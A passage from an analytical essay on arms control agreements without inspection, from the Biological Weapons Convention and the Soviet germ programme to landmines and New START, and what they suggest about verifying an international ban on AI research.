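Under Article I, each party promises "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The promise also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes.

The convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological weapons, but it does not ban research. Research therefore becomes unlawful only when it turns into development, and the convention does not define the boundary between them. A British draft of 1969 would also have prohibited research aimed at producing the weapons.

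The treaty bans germs held without a peaceful purpose, rather than listing forbidden ones. Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but it could hardly give a peaceful reason for keeping several tonnes. The test covers germs that nobody has created yet and allows medical work to continue. Quantity is good evidence of what a factory is for, but it is almost no help in judging research, which may need only a flask, so anyone checking the research would have to judge the scientists' intentions.

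A test of purpose would be even weaker for AI than for biology, because nearly all AI research has some peaceful justification. The MIRI draft treaty avoids this problem by restricting research based on where it leads instead of why someone is doing it. As a result, it restricts far more work that is harmless.

The other main articles forbid the parties to help anyone else acquire the weapons (Article III) and require them to take the national measures needed to enforce the ban (Article IV). The parties have passed more than 1,500 laws and regulations for this purpose, though a 2023 review by VERTIC, an organisation that studies treaty verification, still found gaps.

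A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The parties have held two formal consultative meetings. At the first, in 1997, Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from a plane. Nine of the states that submitted reports said the evidence did not support Cuba, while China and Vietnam called it inconclusive. The second meeting, in 2022, dealt with Russia's claim that the United States was running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and it ended without agreement. Russia then made the only complaint the Security Council has received under Article VI. Experts have debunked the claim, but the convention has no inspectors who could have visited the laboratories and cleared the United States.

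Nobody ever used Article VI against the Soviet Union, which could have vetoed any investigation.

### The Soviet programme

The Red Army had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. Around the time the Soviet Union signed the convention, it greatly expanded the programme and put much of it into Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that also made medical products. At its height the programme employed up to 65,000 people at several hundred sites. They turned the germs that cause smallpox, plague, anthrax, tularemia, glanders and Marburg fever into weapons. The work continued until at least 1992.

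The first strong public clue came from an accident in 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed between about 65 and 100 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. For years, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the American government to give up germ weapons. In 1992 Meselson took a team to the city, and they found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the same year that "our military developments were the cause", so Western governments got a clear answer only thirteen years after the outbreak.

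Western governments learned much more about the Soviet program from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first senior insider to talk. He defected to Britain in 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention came into force. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, left for the United States in 1992.

The Soviet programme provides a rough check on the previous section's formula for leaks. If each of 65,000 people had a 0.5 percent chance of talking in a given year, somebody would have talked within a day or two. Most of them probably did not know what the programme was for. But even if only 650 did, one informant in fourteen and a half years is about 0.01 percent per person per year, a fiftieth of the 0.5 percent assumed in the formula. At that rate, a secret AI project of 200 people would have about a 2 percent chance of a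 leak in its first year and 18 percent over ten years. A single defection is a poor basis for an estimate, and a project in an open country would probably leak sooner, because Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad. But the Soviet case is strong evidence against the idea that large secrets come out quickly by themselves.

The Soviet leaders also faced only a small penalty when they were exposed, and in the cheating game a small penalty does not deter cheating, even if exposure is likely. President George H. W. Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with what Pasechnik had told them, but mostly in private, because they did not want to spoil their other business with him.

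In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites to confirm that biological weapons work had stopped. David Kelly, a British weapons expert who took part, called the agreement "a significant achievement" for the evidence it gave of Soviet violations between 1975 and 1991. But he thought it had "failed dramatically" because Russia never fully accounted for the old programme or for the work it had continued. In 2021 the US State Department still judged that Russia had an offensive programme.

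### What the participants said about their motives

Soviet participants later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too. Alibek wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues took it for granted that Nixon's announcement was a trick. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of a programme.

The United States may have encouraged the Soviet Union's mistaken belief that the Americans had a secret germ weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of one. If he is right, the reports were meant to waste Soviet money but also helped to undermine the treaty.

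Alibek was probably sincere, but his account is weak evidence of why the programme existed. He wrote it years later, as a defector with good reason to explain himself. He also describes what the staff believed, and managers who need scientists for illegal work have an obvious reason to tell them that the enemy does it too. The leaders who ordered the expansion in the early 1970s may have had other reasons, and most of the relevant Soviet files are still closed.

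Another fairly well documented motive was to modernise Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West after the state suppressed genetics for decades. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering had military uses, and the money that followed also paid for modern laboratories. Igor Domaradskij, another senior scientist in the programme, described this in his memoirs. Neither American inspections in the Soviet Union nor Soviet inspections in America would have removed this motive.

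If fear of American cheating had been the main reason for the Soviet programme, the visits of 1991 should have ended it and made it easy for Russia to account for it afterwards. That did not happen. Suspicion probably made the programme easier to justify and staff, but there is little evidence that it was the cause. The Soviet example is therefore weaker support than it first seems for the suspicion premise in the critics' case against unverified bans.

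### When defence looks like attack

Since the convention permits protective work, a state may study how an enemy would make and spread a disease. In September 2001 the *New York Times* described three secret American projects of this kind. In Bacchus, a team built a small germ plant from equipment bought openly, to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Jefferson concerned a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified.

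The Bush administration said all three projects were defensive and therefore legal. Several international lawyers disagreed. They pointed out that the United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations to the other parties, and argued that the ban on weapons and delivery devices has no exception for defence, so building the bomblet broke the treaty whatever its purpose.

In 2003 Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel warned that some of the work planned at a new American biodefence centre, such as modifying germs and modelling how they spread, resembled parts of earlier offensive programmes. An outsider who saw this work might reasonably conclude that the United States was breaking the treaty. Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention.

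A ban on AI research would run into the same difficulty as the Biological Weapons Convention if it allowed work on safety. Researchers who want to know how a dangerous system might behave often have to build something like it. A government could use that exception to hide banned research, and one that was following the rules could be suspected of breaking them.

### Three decades of talks on verification

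The parties first tried to build confidence without inspectors. In 1986 they agreed to exchange annual reports on high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, and in 1991 they extended the reports to cover past offensive and defensive programmes. Just over half of the parties submit reports, and nobody checks them.

After the Cold War, the convention's member states set up a group of government experts, VEREX, to examine whether verification was scientifically feasible. It met four times in 1992 and 1993 and considered 21 measures. Some could be done remotely, such as monitoring publications and taking satellite pictures. Others required access to a site, such as interviewing staff, auditing records, taking samples and medically examining workers. The experts also considered how each measure would affect research and trade secrets. They concluded that some of the measures would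 strengthen the convention and could increase confidence "to varying degrees", but they did not promise that inspectors would catch violators.

Three features of biology make inspection difficult. A small sample can quickly grow into enough for military use, nearly all the equipment has peaceful uses, and a violator can destroy the germs before inspectors arrive. All three have close parallels in AI. For example, a violator could delete a program at least as easily as sterilise a tank of germs.

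Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995 and ran for 24 sessions. In March 2001 the chairman circulated a 210-page draft. It would have created an international organisation whose inspectors would regularly visit declared sites and investigate suspicious ones. That July the United States rejected the draft and the approach behind it. It said the protocol would not improve compliance and would endanger American security and commercial secrets.

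Drug and biotechnology companies helped defeat the protocol. A microbe that a company has spent years improving may be its most valuable property, and a visitor could take it away on a swab. The American drug makers' association opposed routine visits and wanted inspections only when there was a specific suspicion. The chemical industry, by contrast, had helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The protocol also failed because American defence officials wanted to protect secret biodefence work, and many sincerely doubted that visits to declared sites would find hidden ones. Negotiators were also still divided over export controls and over what the visits should cover.

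In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the draft protocol demanded enough access to threaten secrets and too little to reassure a suspicious government.

The convention has had a support unit since 2006. It began with three staff and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. A fourth post has since been added, but it is funded only until 2027. The organisation that oversees the chemical weapons treaty has about 500 employees.

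The parties returned to verification in December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce it with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after more than two decades of American resistance to verification. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel regards the speech as a useful political signal, but adds that no expert expects AI to close the gap in the convention by itself. Some experts increasingly doubt that true verification is possible.

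Little followed from the speech. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by an observer with 29 years' experience of the meetings, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that his government published no plan. In December 2025 American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again only at the end, without connecting it to AI. The officials avoided questions about how anyone would check that such a system worked. The annual meeting of the parties broke down the same day because Russia blocked the agenda.

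Russia publicly demanded a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism in August 2023, according to TASS's *РФ выступает за принятие протокола к конвенции о запрете биооружия*. But *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), CBW Events' daily reports from the talks, names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

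By the end of that session, in August 2026, delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5 percent of the draft report and almost all of its passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The talks are further from success than that figure suggests. The group decides by consensus, and a state that has accepted a paragraph may abandon it if the whole report fails. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the remaining dispute over controls on exports of biological materials and technology as deep. The agreed passage on verification concerns what future talks should cover. According to The Trench, an earlier version of the draft proposed another working group to develop measures to detect and deter violations.

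The group's last session before its mandate runs out is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". If the group succeeds, the parties can take up its report at their 2027 review conference, but they would still have no inspectors more than half a century after signing the convention.

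### Did the treaty fail?

The simplest reading is that the Biological Weapons Convention failed, since the largest biological weapons programme in history grew while it was in force. The Soviet Union kept its specialists at work while those in the United States moved on to other jobs, as critics of unverified bans would predict.

The treaty does not seem to have left the United States worse off, as the country had already given up biological weapons for its own reasons. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war, and it could not extract concessions with weapons it denied having. The only people the Soviet programme is known to have killed in large numbers were Soviet citizens in Sverdlovsk. A lead in AI, by contrast, could be useful even if kept secret.

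From 1980 the United States openly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, but it did not go back to making biological weapons itself. It spent more on defence against them instead. This is a counterexample to the claim that distrust must destroy an unverified ban, though restraint was easy for the United States because it did not think a biological arms race was worth winning.

On the second reading, the treaty worked for nearly everyone else. CBW Events points out that biological weapons did not spread in the way many commentators had feared and gives the convention much of the credit. No state today admits to having the weapons or claims a right to use them. A comparison of some of the main programmes before and after the treaty gives this reading only partial support:

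| State | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Large programme until 1945 | None known |
| Britain | Programme from the 1940s to the 1950s | None known |
| United States | Programme from 1943 to 1969 | None known; disputes over defensive projects |
| Soviet Union | Programme from the 1920s | Much larger programme until at least 1992 |
| Iraq | None known | Programme from about 1985; signed in 1972 but ratified only in 1991 |
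| South Africa | No significant programme | Small programme in the 1980s and early 1990s |
| North Korea | Unclear | Programme, according to the US government |

Japan, Britain and the United States had all ended their biological weapons programmes before the treaty existed, so it cannot have been the reason they stopped. Any benefit must lie in programmes that states never started or never restarted, and those are hard to count. The number of violators is also uncertain. In 2001 the United States accused Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea of having secret programmes, but after it invaded Iraq in 2003 it found no such programme there.

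Most of the 189 parties would probably never have built biological weapons anyway. Chad and Djibouti have not joined, and nobody suspects them of making any. Chemical weapons, which states could lawfully possess until the 1990s, offer a better comparison. Before then, the superpowers kept large stocks, and Iraq, Syria and Libya acquired their own. Biological weapons spread to fewer states. The ban may be part of the reason, but chemical weapons are also more useful on a battlefield because they act within minutes and stay roughly where an army puts them.

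The convention probably made a modest difference to undecided states. It gave officials who opposed biological weapons a legal argument, and governments that wanted the weapons had to hide the work. The states that wanted them badly enough built them anyway. This is discouraging for a ban on AI research, because the governments that matter most want advanced AI far more than most governments ever wanted biological weapons.

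The Biological Weapons Convention offers almost no evidence on whether private firms would obey an unverified ban on profitable research, because no company ever had a large market for biological weapons to give up.

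## Other arms agreements without inspection

Other agreements without inspectors have fared better than the Biological Weapons Convention. The table compares seven of them. The last row covers the limits in New START, the final treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, after the treaty expired in February 2026.

| Agreement | What it limits | Would a breach show without inspectors? | How much did states want the weapon? | What happened |
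|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, 1899 | Use of shells that spread poison gas | Yes, but only after an attack | Little in 1899, a lot by 1915 | Broken in the First World War |
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | Number and size of large warships | Number yes, exact size hardly | A lot | Numbers kept until Japan left at the end of 1936; Italy and Japan built oversized cruisers |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use of gas and germ weapons in war | Usually | Varied with the enemy | Italy and Iraq broke it; the powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War kept it in battle |
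| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Launches yes, contents hardly | Little | No known breach |
| American and Soviet pledges, 1991 | Short-range nuclear weapons on land and at sea | Hardly | Little by then | Both withdrew thousands; the US says Russia did not finish |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Use and transfer | Partly, through eye injuries | Little | No confirmed breach |
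| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Everything from development to use | Use yes, small stocks no | A lot for states that fear invasion | Mostly kept; five states left in 2025–26 |
| New START limits after expiry, 2026 | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | Missiles and bombers yes, warheads no | Somewhat | Missile and bomber limit probably kept; warheads unknown |

### Poison gas

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, Germany, France and other powers promised not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. No army had such a shell at the time. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, refused to sign, partly because nobody could yet know whether gas would be decisive, or whether it would be crueller than drowning a ship's crew at night. Britain did not join until 1907.

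The promise failed within the first year of the First World War. French troops used tear gas in August 1914, and in October the Germans fired shells that contained both an irritant and shrapnel, so spreading gas was arguably not the shells' sole purpose. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French trenches. Germany's defenders argued that a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain retaliated with chlorine five months later, and by the end of the war gas had killed or injured around a million people.

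Germany had not needed a secret weapons programme before the war because its dye factories already made chlorine, which the chemist Fritz Haber turned into a weapon in only a few months. The promise not to use gas was easy to make in 1899, when gas had no proven military use. In the winter of 1914, the armies were stuck in trenches, and Germany was short of explosives but had the world's best chemical industry.

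The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of poison gas in war, whatever the device. States could still make and store gas, and many reserved the right to use it in reply, so the protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first. Italy broke it in Ethiopia in 1935, and Iraq broke it against Iran in the 1980s. Both used gas against an enemy that had little or none.

In the Second World War, by contrast, Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of gas, and none of them used it against the others in battle. Germany had a secret lead, because its chemists had discovered the first nerve agents. But Otto Ambros, who helped direct their production, is said to have told Hitler in 1943, wrongly, that the Allies could probably make them too. If the story is true, a mistaken suspicion helped to restrain Germany when Hitler was deciding whether to use a weapon he already had.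 Suspicion had the opposite effect in the Soviet germ programme, where it made cheating easier to justify, because Soviet leaders were deciding whether to develop a weapon.

### Blinding lasers

In 1995 governments again banned the use of a weapon that armies hardly had. Lasers that could blind a person from far away had become small enough for a soldier to carry, and Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned against them for years. The resulting protocol forbids its parties to use or transfer lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. It has no inspectors, and it does not restrict development, production or possession. Lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people briefly remain legal, even if they sometimes damage eyes by accident.

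The negotiations seem to have changed at least one government's plans. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could harm eyesight, but the Pentagon cancelled it in October 1995, the month delegates agreed on the protocol. A Chinese company advertised a blinding laser at arms fairs that year. China later joined the protocol, and the company reportedly stopped making the weapon around 2000. Pilots and sailors have since reported eye injuries from lasers, but it is hard to prove who aimed the beam and what it was for.

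Like the declaration of 1899, the protocol banned use, allowed research and came before the weapon was in service. It has lasted far longer, probably because armies gave up very little. A rifle works at similar distances and in worse weather, goggles can protect troops against many lasers, and the permitted lasers do most of the jobs officers care about. No army has yet seen blinding lasers as the way out of a stalemate.

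### Landmines

In Ottawa in December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty against anti-personnel mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty bans developing, making, storing, transferring and using them. Parties report on their stocks every year, and a majority of them can send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator, but nobody carries out routine inspections. Campaigners do much of the monitoring and publish a yearly survey, *Landmine Monitor*. They can do this because mines leave victims. For 2025, the survey recorded at least 6,929 deaths and injuries from mines and other explosives left over from wars.

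Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored anti-personnel mines. Most of these countries had little use for mines, but Finland's army wanted them for the long border with Russia. Finland therefore did not join until 2012, and then destroyed about a million mines.

Russia never joined the Ottawa Convention, and its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led five of its neighbours to leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025. The treaty requires six months' notice, and the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. Lithuania plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros on buying and making mines, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention*. Finland wants a million mines, about as many as it had destroyed, as Overton reported in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026).

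The drafters foresaw that a state might want to leave during a war, and wrote that a withdrawal cannot take effect until the fighting ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave, and instead declared that it had "suspended" the treaty. Global Rift notes that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts all deny that it can do so. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, complained in 2025 that states were keeping such treaties in peacetime and dropping them when war came or security worsened, although the treaties are meant to govern conduct in war.

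The five states that left did so openly, though they could have built up stocks in secret. This gave their neighbours six months' warning and kept the treaty intact for everyone else. But the treaty had restrained them only while they thought a land war was unlikely.

### New START after its expiry

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its thorough inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. The treaty ran without inspectors for its last six years, and without the regular exchange of data for the last three.

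Even then, the United States reported no large breach. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, one below the limit. In its report for 2024, the State Department judged that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year, but was confident that Russia had not gone far beyond it.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said his country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down Putin's offer of a mutual pledge, but Lewis's *The 700 Club* (2026) says Washington never formally answered it.

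Both countries have probably kept to the limit on missiles and bombers so far. In November 2026 Lewis wrote that both were still under 700, although his figures of 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia are the last ones they exchanged, in September 2022. Analysts can count silos, submarines and bombers in satellite images, so a large increase would be hard to hide. But either country could load more warheads onto missiles it already has, and satellite images would not show the difference.

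Staying within the treaty's limits has also required little sacrifice. Building missiles takes years, and some analysts think Russia wants to avoid the cost of an arms race while it is paying for a war, according to Newsmax's *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026), a Reuters report. The few months since the treaty expired are therefore little evidence of what either government would do if it saw an advantage in exceeding the limits.

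Lewis wants the United States, Russia and China each to pledge to stay at or below 700 missiles and bombers. By his estimate China has about 492, or 642 if it has loaded every launcher, so none of the three would have to make cuts. He leaves out warheads because checking them would require inspections beyond anything China has accepted. Like the 1963 test ban, his proposal would cover only what states can see.

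### When rivals accept light monitoring

In *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Some provide for intrusive inspections, while others rely only on each party's reports about itself.

She explains the choice by how sure a government is about its rival. If it is confident that the rival wants the same restraint, the two may need no written agreement. When a change of leader or domestic unrest makes the rival less predictable, the government hedges by putting the understanding in writing, with light monitoring. A government that is confident its rival would cheat signs nothing, but if upheaval on the other side makes it less sure, it may risk an agreement, though only with heavy monitoring.

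Vaynman's main example of the second path is the INF treaty of 1987. Three months before the signing, President Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Moscow also had doubts, because a scandal and a lost election had weakened Reagan. In her doctoral dissertation, *Enemies in Agreement* (2014), Vaynman tested the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. She found that changes of leader and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after allowing for other causes, and that the type of monitoring depended on earlier relations in the way she expected.

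A variation on the first cheating game shows how this can work. As before, a state scores 3 if both sides show restraint, 0 if it is deceived and 1 if there is no agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors lower a state's score by 0.5 by exposing its secrets, and that they prevent 40 percent of intended cheating.

| Chance that the rival means to cheat | No agreement | Agreement without inspectors | Agreement with inspectors |
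|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | **2.7** | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | **1.6** |
| 90% | **1** | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The best choice in each row is in bold. With these numbers, a state should accept an agreement without inspectors only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 42 percent, and should refuse any agreement if it thinks the chance is above 83 percent.

How dangerous the weapon is seems to matter less. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using criteria such as the number of checks, how far inspectors can go and whether visits are automatic. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored only about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, and there were many exceptions, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which scored 19. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better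 than danger does, and note that Washington and Moscow could demand strict checks from each other because they were evenly matched. The scores came from a two-day workshop and depend on weights the team chose, so small differences mean little.

The four agreements with the highest scores were START I, New START, the INF treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and none is still in operation. The treaties that keep nuclear weapons off the seabed and military bases out of Antarctica scored below 18, and both remain in force. States demand strict monitoring for weapons they badly want, and agreements about such weapons are more likely to end in a quarrel, but the monitoring itself does not shorten a treaty's life.

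### What separates the kept from the broken

An arms agreement is easier to maintain without inspection if a breach is visible early enough for the others to respond, as it was with battleships. Smaller breaches of the naval treaty escaped notice. Britain, for example, found out that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was well over the legal size only in 1936, when the ship came into Gibraltar for repairs. Everyone at Ypres could see the cloud of gas, but that breach became visible too late to prevent the attack. Visibility is not essential, though. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents made pledges in speeches, without a treaty or any checks, and both sides withdrew thousands of warheads that the other could not count. However, Coe and Vaynman point out that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

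**Low value** is an explanation that fits more of the cases. A nuclear weapon in orbit is slower to reach most targets, less accurate and more expensive than a missile on the ground. By 1991 short-range nuclear weapons had lost most of their purpose, and both governments feared that some would go missing as the Soviet Union fell apart. But this explanation is circular if the only evidence that a state did not want a weapon is that it did not build one. A weapon's value can also change. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. Such a weapon would have a use that orbital bombs lacked in 1967. Developing it would be legal, because the treaty bans only putting it in space.

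Fear of retaliation in kind explains well when states have used gas. Italy and Iraq attacked enemies who could hardly retaliate, and Germany in 1915 expected its chemical industry to keep it ahead of its enemies. This fear depends on the victim also having the weapon, so it deters use best under a ban that still lets states build and store the weapon. For the same reason, it cannot stop states from building it.

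**Bans on use** are easier to monitor without inspection because use is a public act with victims and witnesses. Of the seven agreements, only the landmine treaty forbids development, and mines were an old technology by 1997, with few discoveries left to make. None of the seven had to stop scientists from finding something new. But if a treaty allows development, a party can prepare lawfully and break the ban when it likes.

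### The selection problem

All these comparisons share a weakness, because states choose which treaties to sign. Suppose a hundred states join a ban. Ninety never wanted the weapon. Of the other ten, the ban stops two and eight build it in secret. Then 92 percent of the parties comply, but the treaty has changed the conduct of only two. If the ten had refused to join, compliance would be perfect and the treaty would have achieved nothing. Vaynman describes a school of thought that goes further and holds that agreements merely reflect what powerful states already want. Her book does not settle the question, because it explains when rivals sign, not whether signing changes what they do.

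Her findings imply that the problem is worse for agreements without inspectors. If states accept light monitoring mainly when they already expect restraint, these agreements will have a good record even if they restrain nobody. Their record also looks better than it is because people count a secret breach as compliance until somebody discovers it, as many did for years with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

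The best evidence against the sceptics comes from states that gave up weapons they wanted and went back to them once the treaty no longer bound them. After 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped or abandoned large warships already under construction. Within a year of leaving the treaty, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Finland destroyed its mines when it joined the landmine treaty and is now replacing them. In both cases the treaty restrained a reluctant state for more than a decade. But other countries could see a half-built battleship, and Finland was a democracy with a free press, so neither case shows that a ban could restrain a reluctant state that was able to cheat in secret.

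### Where a ban on AI research falls

AI research is harder to detect than anything in the table. Even a warhead is an object that somebody has to build, store and guard. A breach of a research ban would probably first become visible when a state used the new method in a large training run or deployed the result, so in this respect AI research is more like gas than battleships.

A ban on AI research also compares badly on the value of what governments would give up. Armies could use rifles instead of blinding lasers, but they have no substitute in sight for much more capable AI. Arms control has sometimes relied on rivals accepting that they were equal and vulnerable to each other, and War on the Rocks warns that a race which might give the winner a lasting monopoly offers no such basis for restraint. If governments came to believe that superintelligence would destroy its owner, they would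 value it less than any weapon in the table, and a ban might hold for the same reason that they kept nuclear bombs out of orbit.

If one side broke a research ban, the other could retaliate by resuming its own research. That threat could deter a cheat with only a small lead, but the other side would have to notice the violation, and resuming research would come too late against a decisive lead. The restraint in using poison gas during the Second World War came from stocks that both sides had already built, whereas a research ban is meant to stop anyone from getting that far.

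Finally, a research ban applies at an earlier stage than any of the seven agreements. Its supporters can point to 1915, when a ban on use alone left a country with a strong chemical industry able to produce a new weapon within months. A treaty that banned only the most dangerous AI systems and left research free would leave its parties in a similar position. But a research ban could not rely on the victims and witnesses who made it possible to monitor the bans on use and on mines without inspectors.

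States that left the landmine treaty did so because of a neighbour that had never joined. If only one of China and the United States joined a research ban, it would have the same reason to leave. If both joined, an exit clause requiring several months' notice might be useful, since a government that lost confidence in the ban could leave lawfully instead of cheating, and its rival would get a warning.

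By Vaynman's account, two governments as suspicious of each other as the United States and China should want either heavy monitoring or no agreement. If they still signed a research ban without inspectors, the most likely explanations would be that neither expected to give up much or that both had become afraid of the research itself.

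## Reputation, retaliation and law as reasons for states to comply

In the cheating game, a single number represented the whole penalty for a state caught breaking the ban. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman divided such penalties into three parts in *How International Law Works* (2008). The political scientist Thompson describes them as reciprocity (other states stop cooperating too), retaliation (other states punish the violator) and reputation (other states no longer trust the violator enough to make new agreements with it). Guzman assumes that states are selfish and have no particular affection for international law.

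Each part of the penalty depends on somebody finding out about the breach, but none requires an inspector. A defector or an intercepted message can do just as well. The three parts differ in who has to find out:

| Part of the penalty | Who has to learn of the breach | What follows under a research ban |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The main rival | It resumes its own research |
| Retaliation | States able to do harm, and usually their allies | Sanctions, visa bans or sabotage |
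| Reputation | Any government that might sign a later agreement | It refuses, or asks for stricter terms |

Suppose the penalty of 5 in the earlier game consists of 2 for the rival's return to research, 2 for sanctions and 1 for lost reputation. If the breach has a 30 percent chance of becoming public, the expected penalty is 1.5, which outweighs the gain of 1 from cheating. Suppose instead that the rival's spies have a 30 percent chance of discovering the breach, but the rival can prove it to others only half the time. The expected penalty falls to 0.3 × 2 + 0.15 × 3, or 1.05, which is barely enough to deter cheating. If the rival always keeps quiet to protect its spies, the expected penalty is only 0.6, which is too small to deter cheating.

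The accused state will also defend itself. Morse and Pratt (2019) studied how Sweden and Israel responded to accusations that they had broken the international rules against torture. In their account, a government first denies the charge or calls the breach an accident. It then tries to persuade its audience that future breaches are unlikely, for example by playing down the offence or promising again to obey the rules. A government accused of banned AI research could easily deny it by saying that the work was for a permitted product. Soviet officials kept up their denials for years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

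A tribunal might settle disputes over compliance. Brewster (2013) describes the conventional view that a formal ruling makes a breach more damaging to a state's reputation, because it establishes the breach authoritatively and publicises it widely. A research ban could have a tribunal without inspectors, but the judges would depend on whatever evidence the accuser was willing to reveal.

### Do states comply because treaties ask little?

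Penalties matter less if most states keep their promises anyway. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states tend to comply with treaties. Officials cannot constantly recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so they follow the existing rule. Their government helped write the treaty, so it serves at least some of their government's interests. Officials also feel obliged to obey the law, and anyone in the bureaucracy who proposes an open violation will have to work hard to persuade colleagues.

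Chayes and Chayes admit that states' tendency to comply with treaties is an assumption nobody can test. Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate. They think that when states fall short, the cause is seldom deliberate defiance and more often an ambiguous treaty, a lack of means to carry it out, or the time the necessary changes take.

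The first two explanations would often apply to a research ban. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop space-based missile defences, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, as Congress read it, prohibited tests of their "components". A legal unit in the Defense Department reviewed each planned test against its own detailed rules and usually concluded that the device was too weak to count as a component, although an outsider could not necessarily have seen this. The rules were secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. Under a research ban, government lawyers would have to draw similar lines between permitted and banned AI research, and a rival could not check whether they had done so honestly.

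Even a capable government may fail to control its companies. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which both had export controls and wanted to enforce them. A government that had signed a research ban might likewise miss a laboratory on its territory. If another government discovered the laboratory, it could not easily tell whether the first had missed it or protected it.

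*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) offers a less comforting explanation for high compliance, which is again the selection problem. Most treaties require little change in behaviour, so they need little enforcement. In the paper's analogy, a school board member finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after losing three quarters of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

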